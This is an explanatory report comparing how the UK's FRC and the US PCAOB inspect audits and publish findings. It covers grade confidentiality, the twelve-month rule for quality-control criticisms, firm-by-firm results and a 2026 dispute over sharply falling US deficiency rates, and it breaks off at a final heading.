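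In December 2025, however, the FRC had named a company in an enforcement case when it announced an investigation into EY's audit of Shell's 2024 accounts (*Investigation regarding an audit of Shell plc by Ernst & Young LLP*, 2025). The investigation will consider whether EY broke the rules on partner rotation. Shell had disclosed on 2 July 2025 that EY had reported a breach, and RTÉ reported that Shell's financial statements did not change. The FRC stressed that it was not investigating Shell and that opening an investigation does not mean it has found, or will find, a breach.

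In a statement quoted by RTÉ, EY linked the rotation breach on "one engagement" to the disclosure of 2 July, so the fault in EY's transparency report almost certainly concerns the Shell audit. The inspection finding about the lead partner probably does too, since it describes the same kind of breach and EY discovered it at about the same time, but the FRC has not confirmed this. The public could make these connections only because Shell made an announcement and the FRC opened an investigation. Otherwise, the inspection finding would have remained anonymous.

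### The dispute over individual grades

The dispute began with the Competition Commission's investigation of the audit market, completed in 2013. The Commission recommended that the audit committees of FTSE 350 companies disclose in their annual reports whether the FRC had reviewed the company's audit, what its main findings and grade were, and how the committee and the auditor were responding. The company, rather than the regulator, would publish the grade.

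The FRC (2014) accepted part of this. It supported giving investors better information, but told audit committees not to disclose the grade. A committee that thought a finding was significant should describe it in its own words and say what the committee and the auditor would do about it. The FRC gave up its right to keep the findings confidential so that companies could do this. But the auditor also had confidentiality rights, and the FRC let the company and the auditor decide what to tell shareholders. An audit firm could therefore influence what its client's shareholders learned about the firm's mistakes.

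The FRC promised to consult in 2015 and 2016 on whether grades should be public, but they remained confidential, and the Kingman Review returned to the question in 2018. According to IAS Plus' *Publication of AQR reports*, a summary on an accounting website run by Deloitte, Kingman recommended that a new regulator work towards publishing each inspection report in full, including the grade. He considered this a major step that would require a high level of confidence in the inspection process, and he recommended that until then the regulator publish the reports without names. The FRC's annual review partly does this by including anonymised findings, but only a selection of them, not complete reports.

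The government's March 2021 white paper proposed letting the regulator publish inspection reports, in full or in summary, without the consent of the audit firm or the company. It included safeguards against publishing sensitive information about companies. In its 2022 response to the consultation, the government instead asked the FRC to look for improvements that did not need new legislation, to keep seeking consent where possible, and to ask investors how the reports could be more useful.

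The government had therefore already dropped publication without consent from its plans when it abandoned the audit reform bill on 20 January 2026. The ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering a new definition of PIEs, stronger powers for the regulator and the accountability of directors, and does not mention inspection reports. The minister, Blair McDougall, said the government still wanted to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing when Parliament had time. A future law could include a power to publish, but the government has not proposed such a power since 2022.

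### The arguments for and against publishing grades

In 2014 the FRC worried that readers would mistake a poor audit grade for a judgment on the company's accounts. If the public learned that the audit of Company Y, the furniture retailer, got a grade 4 because the goodwill forecast went untested, the company's share price might fall and its lenders might charge more, even if its accounts were correct.

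But Company Y's shareholders have a good reason to want to know the grade. They were relying on the auditor to test the forecast, and it didn't. Keeping the grade secret can mislead them too, because they see a clean audit opinion and may assume the work behind it was thorough. Under the competition authority's proposal, companies would have published the grade together with the findings and the response, which would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding. Company Y could have reported in the same place that the auditor had since tested the forecast and found no problem.

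Evidence from the Kingman Review, the Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council, supports both sides. According to the minutes of its *Advisory Group Meeting* (2018), inspection findings very rarely led to changes in a company's accounts or showed that an audit opinion was inappropriate. Readers who took a poor grade to mean that the accounts were wrong would therefore usually be mistaken, as the FRC feared. But the FRC could publish this fact alongside the grades, and should add that inspectors read only part of each audit file, so errors in the accounts may be more common than inspections reveal.

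The FRC also argued that a single figure would distract readers from the audit committee's account of what mattered. This may be true of a grade published alone, but the grade could appear alongside that account. The FRC already publishes headline rates next to detailed findings and expects readers to handle both.

The FRC's alternative is for committees to describe significant findings in their own words. Its serious weakness is that a committee oversees the auditor and probably recommended it, so it may have an interest in playing down the auditor's mistakes. If a committee reports nothing, shareholders cannot tell whether the inspectors found nothing or the committee decided their findings were unimportant. The list of inspected audits helps a little, because shareholders at least know when to ask. One advantage over a grade is that the committee has to explain how it judged the findings.

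A poor grade might also reduce confidence in a company's accounts, as the FRC warned, and sometimes it should. In the BDO audit where inspectors found an error that the auditors had missed, shareholders had relied on accounts that were materially wrong. The objection is stronger for banks, because depositors who misunderstand a grade may withdraw their money before anyone can explain it. This could justify a delay or an exception for banks, but not keeping a furniture retailer's grade secret.

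Inspection reports can contain sensitive information about a company, such as its sales forecasts or a legal dispute it expects to lose. This is a good reason to keep the full reports confidential, but a weak reason to withhold a grade, which reveals nothing about the company's business, or a short summary with the sensitive details removed.

The FRC already accepts some risk of misunderstanding in enforcement cases. When it announced the investigation into EY's audit of Shell, it named the company and clearly warned what the announcement did not mean. A similar warning could accompany a grade. But investigations are much rarer than poor grades and usually concern more serious problems, so the public has a stronger reason to know about them. Shell had also already disclosed EY's breach, so the announcement did less harm than publishing a poor grade might do to a company whose investors had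 heard nothing about a problem with the audit.

Kingman's point about confidence in the inspection process is harder to answer. If inspectors wrongly treat a weakness as a key finding and give one of a firm's 20 inspected audits grade 3 instead of grade 2, the firm's headline rate falls by five percentage points. If the FRC published individual grades, the same mistake would make the entire published result for that audit wrong. Kingman's advisory group noted that grades affect the reputations of partners as well as firms, so a mistake could also damage a partner's career.

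The FRC could measure how reliable its grades are by having two teams of inspectors grade the same audits separately and checking how often they agree. If they nearly always agreed, the case for publishing individual grades would be much stronger. If they often disagreed about whether an audit deserved grade 2 or 3, the FRC would have a good reason to publish the findings without the grade. Readers would also have a reason to be more careful with the headline rates it already publishes.

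## How does the American system differ?

The PCAOB does not grade audits. It issues a separate report on each firm it inspects, describing the most serious faults in individual audits without naming the companies audited. The report may also include criticisms of the firm's quality system, but these are initially confidential.

### The parts of a PCAOB report

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. It currently inspects six firms annually: the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton. Inspectors choose some audits by risk and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. As in the UK, they read only parts of each file. They discuss any apparent fault with the firm, then describe it in a written comment form, to which the firm can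 reply. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the fault in the report.

| Part | What it covers | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed | Yes, without the company's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | Yes, without the company's name |
| I.C | Possible breaches of the independence rules, including some that the firm reported itself | Yes |
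| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality system | Only if the firm does not deal with them in time |

Part I.A covers two kinds of opinion. Many American auditors give one opinion on a company's accounts and another on its internal controls, the checks it uses to keep those accounts right. Suppose a café chain's auditor confirms the cash balance with the bank but never tests whether anyone at the chain compares the bank statements with the ledger. The auditor may have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts but too little for its opinion on the controls, and that shortfall is a Part I.A deficiency.

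Part I.B is newer. Until June 2020, the public reports left out most faults that did not undermine an audit opinion. In *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a 2020 speech, PCAOB board member J. Robert Brown gave examples of faults that Part I.B had revealed. Some audit teams had not asked the audit committee about fraud, had not completed the audit file on time, or had been late to file the form that names the lead partner.

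The 2020 reports also began to sort the audits in Part I.A into three groups: those where the company had to correct its accounts or the opinion on its controls changed, those with several deficiencies, and those with one. This is the closest the PCAOB comes to a grade, and it says its reports are not meant as "a balanced report card or overall rating tool". Readers still rate firms by the share of their inspected audits that have a Part I.A deficiency. That share fell so far at the Big Four in the 2025 inspections that the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questioned whether the improvement was real.

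As with a poor FRC grade, a Part I.A deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. The PCAOB often cannot tell, because its inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but not the company's books. The audit firm may also have done the missing work by the time the report appears.

### Companies without names

In Part I.A the PCAOB calls companies Issuer A, Issuer B and so on, and gives each company's industry unless that would make the company easy to identify. Unlike the FRC, it does not publish a list of the companies whose audits it inspected. A shareholder in an American bank can therefore read a detailed description of a bad bank audit without knowing whether the bank was theirs.

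PCAOB reports don't name the clients whose audits were inspected, but clients of the smallest firms are easy to identify. In February 2025 the PCAOB released reports that found fault with 16 firms (Thomson Reuters, 2025). One of them, Richey, May & Co. in Colorado, was the main auditor of only one listed company. Auditors have to file a public form for each such audit, so anyone can look up the client. The FRC avoids this risk by combining smaller firms' results, whereas the PCAOB accepts it and publishes a report on every firm.

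The PCAOB decided early on to leave the names of audited companies out of its inspection reports. Brown argued in 2020 that it should reconsider, partly because audit committees may never hear about the faults. The FRC sends its findings to the chair of the audit committee, but an American committee has to ask the audit firm, which does not have to answer. Investors voting on whether to keep the auditor do not know about the faults either. In a large group with several audit firms, the lead auditor may not learn that inspectors faulted another firm's work on the same group. Researchers also lose a way to study whether inspections work.

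Brown thought that naming companies would do them negligible harm, because a deficiency is a finding about the auditor and because enforcement cases often name companies with little apparent damage. Enforcement cases are as weak a comparison here as in the UK. Brown's stronger argument is that an audit firm has one more reason to avoid deficiencies if it expects the PCAOB to name the clients whose audits had them. If the PCAOB would not go that far, Brown suggested that it at least publish a list of inspected companies every few years.

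### Section 104(g)(2), step by step

The PCAOB has much less choice about the quality system. Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids it to publish criticisms of a firm's quality system if the firm deals with them to the satisfaction of the PCAOB's five-member Board within twelve months. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains most of the procedure:

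1. Inspectors write the criticism. They examine the quality system directly, including how the firm pays its partners, accepts clients and checks its own work, and they look for patterns in the faults they found in individual audits.
2. The Board issues the report. The firm receives all of it, but the public does not see Part II.
3. The firm has twelve months from the date of the report to show what it has done about each criticism. The PCAOB expects firms with annual inspections to send a written plan within 60 days.
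4. PCAOB staff assess the firm's remedies and make a recommendation to the Board.
5. The Board decides, separately for each criticism, whether the firm has done enough.
6. If the Board is not satisfied, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision.
7. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. If the Board was satisfied, the criticism stays confidential for good.

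At the fourth step, staff assess whether the remedy changes something, addresses the criticism, is suitably designed, is in operation by the deadline, and works or at least seems likely to work.

Suppose Firm X also audits companies listed in the US. In the summer of 2025, PCAOB inspectors find that the firm cannot tell which of its staff hold shares in the companies it audits. The Board issues its report on 31 March 2026 but leaves the problem out of the public part. Firm X has until 31 March 2027 to respond.

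If Firm X installs software that checks staff shareholdings against its client list, makes everyone use it and penalises those who don't, the Board will probably be satisfied and never publish the criticism. If the software is only half installed by the deadline, Firm X may still satisfy the Board, provided it could not reasonably have finished sooner and can show a plan, a budget and real progress. But if it only repeats last year's training course, the Board will probably publish the criticism, especially if inspectors had made the same criticism before.

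The Board therefore judges what the firm did within the twelve months rather than whether the fault has gone. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper covering 34 firms, found that strong remedies could earn a favourable decision even if later inspections found the same kind of fault. Good results in later inspections could not make up for a poorly designed remedy. Firms were far more likely to satisfy the Board the first time they received a criticism than when the criticism was repeated. The failures included a course on reviewing colleagues' audits that only two of a firm's seven reviewing partners attended, and a firm that only asserted that all its staff took due care.

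A criticism can thus stay confidential even though the firm still has the fault. The Board can also publish a criticism of a firm that fixed the problem after the deadline. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warns that publication implies nothing about work the firm did after the deadline, or about how its quality system compares with those of other firms.

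### Arguments over the twelve-month rule

The main argument for the rule is that it gives firms a reason to act quickly. An audit firm depends on its reputation for careful work, so it has a lot to gain from keeping criticism private. In *Looking to the Future*, a May 2026 speech, PCAOB board member George Botic said this incentive "unquestionably works". He offered no evidence in the speech, although researchers have studied what happens after the PCAOB publishes Part II criticisms.

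The rule also gives the firm and the Board a year to work on the problem in private. The Board believes each firm knows best how to run its own business, so it lets firms design their own remedies, and its staff comment on drafts. A firm might be less frank in these discussions if its clients already knew about the criticism.

One objection is that the public, including audit committees comparing firms, can't tell why a firm has no published criticisms for a given year. Inspectors may have found nothing wrong, the firm may have fixed a serious fault, or the PCAOB may not have reached a decision yet. The published criticisms are also a poor guide to severity, since the PCAOB publishes a minor fault that a firm neglected but must keep a serious one secret if the firm fixed it.

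The delay is also long. The twelve months start only when the Board issues its report, which may be many months after the inspection, and the Board's decision and any SEC review add more time. By then the firm may have different leaders and procedures.

The UK's FRC can press firms to improve without promising them secrecy, since it can publish a fault while the firm's legal deadline for fixing it is still running. The American incentive may still be useful, because some firms might fix faults more slowly without it. But secrecy is justified only if it makes firms respond better than published criticism and a legal deadline would.

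Brown pointed out that the PCAOB withholds more than the law requires. Section 104(g)(2) covers only criticisms and possible defects, so the PCAOB could describe the rest of a firm's quality system. It did so in its first reports on the Big Four, in 2004, but then stopped because it thought a description that left out every criticism could mislead readers. This worry was reasonable, because a page of neutral or favourable remarks about Firm X's procedures would look like approval if the law kept the PCAOB from mentioning the missing share records. Brown thought the PCAOB could solve this problem.

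### Deloitte and Grant Thornton

The PCAOB first used the rule against a Big Four firm on 17 October 2011, when it published its criticisms of the quality system at Deloitte's American firm. The criticisms came from its 2007 inspection, and one was that audit teams did not challenge their clients' managers enough. In its statement on the publication, the Board said that it devotes "considerable time and resources" to checking whether the largest firms have made enough progress, and that it can and does publish its criticisms when they have not.

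More recently, Deloitte has failed to satisfy the PCAOB four times in a row on a different subject, its staff's personal finances. Auditors must not have a financial interest in the companies they audit, so Deloitte requires its senior staff to report their holdings and checks a sample of them each year. On 3 February 2025 the PCAOB published a criticism from its 2021 inspection that Deloitte's system did not give reasonable assurance that staff would follow these rules. It had found the same problem in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

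The table, based on Thomson Reuters' reporting, shows the share of senior staff whom Deloitte's own checks caught not reporting everything they should have. The years appear to be those of the PCAOB's inspections, since the 2021 figures come from checks Deloitte made in 2020.

| Inspection year | Partners and principals | Managing directors and managers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | 38% |
| 2019 | 34% | 29% |
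| 2020 | 25% | 39% |
| 2021 | 20% | 33% |

The rate for partners fell after 2019, but the rate for managers went up and down. Even in the best year, one partner in five had failed to report something, although these staff certify twice a year that they follow the rules. Unreported holdings are not necessarily forbidden, so the figures do not show how many auditors had a real conflict of interest. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year effort to improve its system, including technology that identifies possible conflicts in real time.

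The 2021 figures became public more than four years after the checks they were based on. By then, anyone using them to judge Deloitte had to guess whether the new technology had worked.

On the same day, the PCAOB published criticisms from its 2021 inspection of Grant Thornton's American firm, which is separate from the British firm that the FRC inspects. The criticisms concerned how audit teams tested clients' controls, how far they relied on clients' data and reports, and how partners supervised audits. The PCAOB had criticized all three after its 2019 and 2020 inspections as well. After its 2018 inspection, it had criticized controls testing and supervision, along with staff finances and the second partner's review of each audit. Grant Thornton said it was addressing the findings with new policies, training and technology.

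These cases suggest that the threat of publication is not enough to make firms fix their faults. The threat may matter less to a firm that has already had criticisms published, since a fourth report of the same fault adds little to what the public knows. The PCAOB expects more of firms that repeat a fault, and its staff will not accept a remedy that has already failed. But the public sees only the Part II criticisms that firms failed to address, so we cannot tell from these cases how many faults firms fixed to avoid publication. Nine other firms, including KPMG's Australian firm, also had criticisms published that February.

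### How a firm contests a finding

An American firm can dispute findings at several points, almost entirely in private. It can first respond to the inspectors' comment form. It then receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to challenge any part of it with the Board, which can change the draft.

After the Board issues the final report, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings. The SEC can decline. If it agrees, it considers whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that no reasonable regulator would have made it, which is a test that favours the PCAOB. Unless the SEC orders otherwise, the PCAOB must publish the report without the disputed passages during the review, and this is the main outward sign of a dispute.

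The firm can also go to the SEC later if the Board decides that it has not dealt with a criticism of its quality system. The dispute is then about whether the firm's remedies were good enough, not whether the original criticism was right.

A right to object protects firms against inspectors' mistakes, which matter more when the PCAOB publishes its findings audit by audit. But readers cannot see whether the Board removed any findings, or why. Audit committees can find out more because the law lets firms tell them about confidential findings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that committees ask the auditor for the draft inspection report and any letters contesting it. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that chairs valued open discussion of the PCAOB's quality-system findings with their auditors.

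### The two systems side by side

| Kind of information | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of an inspection | Public: the FRC lists the companies by name | Confidential: the PCAOB gives only the number of audits it inspected at each firm |
| The findings on a named audit | Confidential, including the grade, but the FRC sends them to the audit committee's chair and publishes some without names | Confidential as to the name, but the PCAOB publishes every Part I.A deficiency anonymously |
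| The firm's results added up | Public for each of the six largest firms, and combined for the others | Readers can work them out for every inspected firm from its report |
| The faults in the firm's quality system | Main faults public for the six largest firms, even while they are fixing them | Confidential at first, and public only if the firm does not deal with them within twelve months |

If Firm X were one of the six largest firms, shareholders of its clients in the UK could read about its missing share records within months. They would know which audits inspectors had read, but not what was wrong with each. In the US, they could read about every serious fault in those audits, but not which companies were involved. Both regulators give the firm a year to deal with the share records problem, but the American regulator makes it public only if the firm fails to do so in time.

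### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced everyone on the Board except Botic. In January 2026 it appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

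The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and reduced the chairman's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the cut did not diminish the PCAOB's mission. The SEC has also required the PCAOB to reduce its staff substantially. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). The SEC is setting up its own enforcement group for auditors, which an SEC official said would pursue "fundamental failure" rather than second-guess auditors' judgments, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

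Logothetis wants inspections to focus mainly on the quality system and use individual audits to check how it works in practice. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes him as saying, "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements." The FRC began a similar shift in April 2026. But the effect differs in the US, because inspectors would concentrate on the findings that the law keeps confidential at first.

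In August the PCAOB (2026) published papers that its staff had prepared for an outside advisory group, the Inspections Modernization Council. The Board has not adopted or endorsed the ideas in them. One is to replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a single public section that rates the seriousness of each finding on a three-step scale:

- "Audit failure / not independent" would mean that the auditor needs to do more work to support its opinion, or may not be independent of the client.
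- "Improvement required" would cover significant faults that fall short of this.
- "No / limited improvement required" would cover everything else.

This looks a lot like the three bands in which the FRC publishes its grades. Corporate Board Member's *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities* reports that audit committee members have asked for something similar because they want to know which findings are severe. Under the PCAOB staff's ideas, inspection reports would add some significant findings that they now leave out, but drop the less significant breaches now in Part I.B and the independence breaches that firms report themselves. Criticisms of a firm's quality system would still start out confidential, since only Congress can change section 104(g)(2).

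The staff papers also suggest fewer ordinary inspections at firms that seem less risky. A large firm with lower risks might have 10 to 25 of its audits inspected in the traditional way, plus some others chosen for particular risks. In the 2025 inspections, the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four. Botic supports more attention to quality systems but has warned against inspecting fewer audits before the PCAOB has considered what it might lose. He thinks auditors work more carefully when they believe inspectors may well read their files. Some auditors complain that fear of inspection makes partners do too much work, and Botic takes this as evidence that inspections change behaviour.

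The new approach depends on a standard called QC 1000, which sets out what a firm's quality system must contain. It also requires firms to evaluate that system every year and report the result to the PCAOB. The previous Board adopted the standard in May 2024 and the SEC approved it that September. It was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year.

In September 2026 the new Board voted unanimously to relax the standard on firms' quality systems, after firms had criticised the cost. According to the PCAOB (2026), firms will no longer need an outside person or group to oversee their quality system, and firms that do no audit work under the PCAOB's standards will not have to design a system at all. A firm that finds a fault in one audit will have to consider whether other audits have the same fault only if the fault could have left the firm without enough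 evidence or led it to a wrong conclusion. Firms can also choose the date of their annual evaluation. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

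## How much do published inspection results say about audit quality?

The FRC gave grade 1 or 2 to 79% of the 116 audits it inspected in 2025/26, the same share as the year before. Three audits received grade 4, down from ten. The FRC concludes that audit quality is broadly stable across the market and has improved at the largest firms. Its figures support the second claim fairly well, and they leave little doubt that BDO's audits have been weaker than Deloitte's. They are much less useful for comparing firms with similar results or for tracking one firm from year to year.

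The table shows how many of the inspected audits received grade 1 or 2.

| Firm | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 7 of 12 | 9 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Deloitte | 14 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| EY | 11 of 17 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 17 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Forvis Mazars | 4 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
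| KPMG | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| PwC | 15 of 18 | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 19 |
| All six | 74% | 76% | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| Other PIE audit firms | 22% | 38% | 21% | 38% | 46% |

PwC's last total would have been 20 audits if the FRC had not left out the firm's audit of the retailer WH Smith. The FRC's Conduct Committee had opened an investigation into that audit before inspectors finished reviewing it. An investigation does not mean that the audit was poor, but if the FRC always leaves out audits under investigation, its headline rates will tend to miss some of the worst ones.

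### How much chance could explain

BDO's headline rate of 50% comes from 14 audits. If inspectors had picked those 14 at random from a very large number of BDO audits, the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates of good work that fit the result reasonably well, would run from 27% to 73%. On the same assumption, the interval is 70% to 97% for Deloitte and EY, which each had 18 good results out of 20, and 40% to 89% for Forvis Mazars.

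These intervals are approximate. They are too wide if inspectors review a large share of a firm's audits, and they do not adjust for the FRC's preference for inspecting risky ones.

Some differences are still too large to attribute to chance. If BDO and Deloitte were equally good, a gap as wide as this year's would occur less than one time in 50. The longer record is more convincing. Over five cycles, 35 of BDO's 66 inspected audits (53%) received grade 1 or 2, compared with 81 of Deloitte's 91 (89%). The improvement at the Big Four also looks real. Their combined share of good results rose from 81% (173 of 214) in the first three cycles to 91% (145 of 159) in the last two. Chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in 100.

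Differences among the Big Four can come down to a single audit, as with KPMG's 95% and Deloitte's 90%. Deloitte and PwC each had two audits that fell short, and PwC's result was 89% rather than 90% only because it had one fewer audit in the count.

The results at Forvis Mazars rose from 44% to 90%, then fell to 70%. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025), the FRC called the rise encouraging but said it was too soon to identify a trend. A year later it said the drop did not indicate an overall decline, since the findings were fewer and less severe. Both statements are sensible, because two audits account for the whole drop. The FRC also warns against extrapolating from the inspected audits to the rest of a firm's work.

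### Which audits inspectors read, and how much of each

The lower-risk audits that the FRC added at the six largest firms in 2025/26 were not significantly better than the others. This is reassuring, but the review gives no separate figures for the two groups. If 20 of the 103 audits at these firms were lower-risk, the two groups' headline rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap between higher-risk and other audits was 13 points in 2019/20, and a gap of that size could have existed again in 2025/26 without being statistically significant.

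The headline rate also depends on how much of each file inspectors read. Suppose every area of an audit has a 5% chance of containing a key finding, and a key finding puts the audit in grade 3 or 4. Inspectors who read three areas will give about 14% of audits one of those grades. If they read six areas of the same audits, the share will be about 26%.

Lighter inspections could affect the smaller firms' results. In 2024/25 the FRC began to review fewer areas and spend less time on audits by the smallest PIE audit firms, to reduce the burden on them. In the same year, the headline rate outside the largest six firms rose from 21% to 38%. Firms may well have improved, and the rate can vary a lot from year to year because so few audits are inspected. But readers can't separate the effect of better audits from that of lighter inspections. The reduced scope that the FRC introduced for smaller firms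 in April 2026 will cause the same problem.

### What the headline rate leaves out

The headline rate treats grades 1 and 2 as equal. If inspectors gave 18 of Firm X's 20 audits grade 1 and 18 of a rival's 20 audits grade 2, both firms would report 90%, even though inspectors had found weaknesses in all 18 of the rival's files and nothing worth reporting in Firm X's 18. About nine in ten Big Four audits now get one of these grades, so most of the remaining differences between those firms are probably in the split between grades 1 and 2. The FRC could publish separate figures for the two grades at no extra cost and without identifying any company.

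The FRC separates grades 3 and 4, which is useful because it can show changes that the headline rate doesn't. BDO's headline rate was 50% in both of the last two cycles, but its grade 4 audits fell from four to one. BDO (2026) said it was encouraged by the progress but had more work to do, while the FRC called the level of recurring findings unacceptable.

A flat headline rate can also hide changes in the findings. Among inspections that covered inventory, the share with findings on it fell from 48% to 26% between 2024/25 and 2025/26. The equivalent share for provisions fell from 50% to 30%. Findings on ethics and independence fell from 53% to 36%, while the figures for revenue and impairment rose slightly. An audit team with a key finding can fix several lesser problems without changing its grade.

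### Why other inspectors reach different results

In 2025/26, the professional bodies put 92% of the audits they inspected at PIE audit firms outside the largest six into one of their top two categories. The FRC's figure for these firms was 46%, but it covers different audits. The professional bodies inspected the firms' audits of private companies, charities, pension schemes and smaller AIM companies.

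The FRC's explanation is that the audits it inspects are larger and more complex, and that PIE audits bring extra challenges. In 2025 it also mentioned differences in inspection scope. Complexity surely matters, but it doesn't explain everything, because audits of the largest companies received better grades. In 2023/24, 87% of the FTSE 350 audits that the FRC inspected at the six largest firms received grade 1 or 2, compared with 74% of all the audits it inspected there, perhaps because the Big Four audit most FTSE 350 companies.

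The professional bodies may also be more lenient than the FRC. Their second category is "generally acceptable", and an audit they place there might get grade 3 from the FRC. Outsiders can't check this because the FRC and the bodies don't publish grades for the same audit. The FRC already reviews samples of the bodies' work, so it could publish how often it would have reached a different result.

Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), a commentary on the review, reports that the professional bodies' results across all PIE audit firms rose from 81% to 92%, but the 81% covers only the firms outside the largest six. The earlier figure for all PIE audit firms was 85%.

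For the largest firms, readers can compare the latest year's results from the FRC, the ICAEW and the firms' own reviewers.

| Firm | FRC: grade 1 or 2 | ICAEW: good or generally acceptable | Firm's own reviews: best category |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 50% | No inspection this year | 89% |
| Deloitte | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| EY | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Forvis Mazars | 70% | 100% | 71% |
| KPMG | 95% | 63% | 66% |
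| PwC | 89% | 100% | 89% |

The FRC has not checked the firms' own figures and warns that the three columns are not directly comparable. Firms define their categories differently. KPMG, for instance, has a middle category for audits that had enough evidence for the opinion but were missing some documentation, which sounds a lot like grade 2. Including it raises KPMG's own figure from 66% to 88%. So the close agreement at four of the firms may be partly coincidence.

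The disagreements at KPMG and BDO are more informative. The ICAEW's 63% for KPMG is five audits out of eight, down from ten out of ten the year before, so chance could account for much of the drop. But KPMG also gave a reason, which was that it did not routinely assign extra specialist support to the non-PIE audits that the ICAEW inspects. A firm can score well with the FRC partly because it gives the most help to the audits the FRC is likely to read. This is good for shareholders in PIEs, but it makes the FRC's headline rate a poor guide to the firm's other audits.

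BDO's own reviewers graded its audits far more generously than the FRC did, and their figure rose from 67% to 89% in a year. BDO says the files the FRC selected had year-ends too early to reflect recent changes, including central reviews of audits in progress, and that later inspections will show the effect. That is plausible, but if BDO's headline FRC rate stays near 50% for another two cycles, its own reviews are probably too lenient.

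### The sudden fall in American deficiency rates

The usual US measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, so a lower figure is better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four's combined rate was 8% in the 2025 inspections, with 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The American firms of BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%) did much worse.

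| Inspection year | Big Four combined | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 21% |
| 2022 | 26% | 46% |
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The 95% intervals, 19% to 40% for 2024 and 2% to 13% for 2025, do not overlap, so the small samples are unlikely to explain the fall. Either EY's audits got much better, or the PCAOB changed which audits it chose or how it judged them.

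In September 2026 George Kramer, who had worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, argued on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that lax oversight may explain part of the fall. He put the odds that EY's improvement was due to chance at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the calculations and Kramer checked them. A standard statistical test gives odds of the same order of magnitude.

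Kramer would have found a smaller improvement believable. The Big Four's rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. He also found it odd that the PCAOB did not explain such good news. When it published the 2024 results, it issued a press release about the improvement and a staff study analysing it, but in August 2026 it only announced six new reports (PCAOB, 2026).

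Kramer's most specific evidence is the dates on the reports. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's Big Four reports 26 February 2025. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He doubts that the gap arose because new Board members needed time to settle in, since they were ready to approve two reports in May. He thinks it more likely that PwC, EY or both contested findings in their drafts and the Board removed some. Another possibility is that the SEC overturned findings, but a redacted report normally appears during an SEC review, and none did.

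Firms had reasons to try a challenge. In July the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm with the steepest fall. Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about EY's report, though he does not accuse them of anything.

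Enforcement had also weakened. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The PCAOB brought 84% of its 2025 actions before its chair resigned on 22 July. This fits Kramer's picture of a less assertive regulator, but enforcement is separate from inspection, so fewer actions do not show that inspectors overlooked bad audits.

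### What Kramer's argument cannot show

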